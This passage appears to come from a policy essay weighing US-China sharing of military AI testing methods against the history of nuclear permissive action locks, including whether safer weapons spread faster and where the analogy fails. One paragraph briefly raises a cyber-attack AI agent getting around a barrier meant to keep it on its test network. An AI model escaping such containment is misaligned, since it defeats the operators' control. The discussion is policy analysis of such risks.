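Some methods for testing military AI are general ideas, like the idea of the lock, while others are closer to its detailed engineering. For example, a Chinese engineer who hears the idea of keeping some test pictures away from the developers can apply it immediately without learning anything about an American weapon. Most of the 22 practices that American and Chinese experts agreed on in 2024 are general ideas like this one.

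Testing how software that identifies landing ships behaves under jamming is closer to engineering. Testers need to know which kinds of jamming to try, how to imitate them and which odd results to investigate. Much of this is tacit knowledge, so an American could teach it properly only by working beside a Chinese team, and each side would see some of the other's failures.

The same division applies to the AI equivalent of a PAL. Washington could publicly recommend that no AI agent built for cyber attacks be able to leave its test network until an officer enters a code. Designing a barrier that a capable agent cannot get around is much harder, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An enemy who understood the design might also find a way to release the agent.

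Software weakens Ding's distinction because it allows complex methods to be shared with less contact. An AI institute can publish a complete testing program online for a rival to run without meeting anyone, which a nuclear engineer could not do with a working lock. But the institute cannot control how others use a public program, and testers still need skill to choose the right questions and interpret the answers. Ding's warning applies almost unchanged to the upper rungs of the ladder of cooperation, where the two sides test a real system together.

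### Would safer weapons spread faster?

One objection to helping a rival is that a military will use a weapon more readily once it trusts it. For the help to do more harm than good, four things would have to be true:

1. Fear of accidents is holding the rival back.
2. The help would remove enough of that fear.
3. The rival would then deploy more weapons, or deploy them sooner.
4. The extra weapons would do more harm than the added safety prevents.

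Fear of accidents sometimes holds governments back. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies partly because he feared accidents. Many Chinese military writers had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI systems in war. The US is a weaker example on AI, because Hegseth has openly accepted more risk in exchange for speed.

Whether outside help would remove the fear depends on the kind of help. A general who distrusts his drones because they hit the wrong ships might trust them more if foreign engineers helped him fix the fault, but he will not trust them more after reading a foreign list of good testing habits.

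Kennedy's locks support the claim that safety leads to deployment. In the spring of 1962, once plans for the locks were under way, he allowed nuclear weapons to be sent to allied forces again. By the early 1970s, the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. NATO's strategy explains much of that growth, but the locks removed an objection to it.

More weapons need not mean more accidents, however. The expected number of mistaken attacks is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of a mistake in each. If better testing cuts that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the rival could have ten times as many encounters without raising the expected number of mistakes. This calculation leaves out deliberate attacks. A weapon that works better is also more useful in a war, and a government may reasonably fear this advantage more than accidents.

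Sharing safety technology could lead a military to deploy weapons sooner or in different places, even if it would eventually deploy them without help. A navy that would deploy armed autonomous boats in 2030 might send them to a disputed reef two years earlier if it trusted them. The usual reply to this concern is that both sides will deploy anyway, so withholding help would only leave both countries with more dangerous weapons. The United States put its first 500 warheads in Europe before it had locks for them, and the US and Chinese militaries are now buying large numbers of drones.

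The objection is therefore strong against help that improves a weapon's aim, but weak against help with features that only restrain the weapon, such as a lock or a stop command.

### Where the comparison fails

Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz take this difference from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who also point out that AI is digital and changes much faster. An American president could decide what to tell Moscow about PALs because the government owned them. The government may not own the best method for testing an AI model, and the company that does may want to keep it from competitors.

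Company and university researchers also have far more contact across borders than weapons scientists ever did. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the most frequent foreign partner in American AI safety research since 2017. The trust that Ding considers necessary may therefore already exist among civilian researchers, but it does not extend to people who test weapons. Governments could easily confuse the two groups.

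The pace of change in AI makes close cooperation harder. The first Chinese delegation came to Los Alamos in 1978, and the joint demonstration in Beijing took place twenty years later. An AI model can be out of date within months, so even if two laboratories built trust in two years, they would then be cooperating on systems that did not exist when they started. Simple ideas are less affected, such as keeping test data from developers, which was good advice ten years ago and still is.

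Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can do this for a dangerous AI model. The lack of one is a bigger problem for bans than for sharing safety methods, since the Americans had no way to check whether Soviet engineers had fitted the locks.

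The most serious difference is that AI safety methods often improve performance, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Developers use the method to make models less harmful, but it also makes them more useful. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had not been. If an American taught a Chinese military laboratory to train its planning software to follow orders more reliably, the risk of an attack nobody ordered would fall, but China's commanders would also get better planning software.
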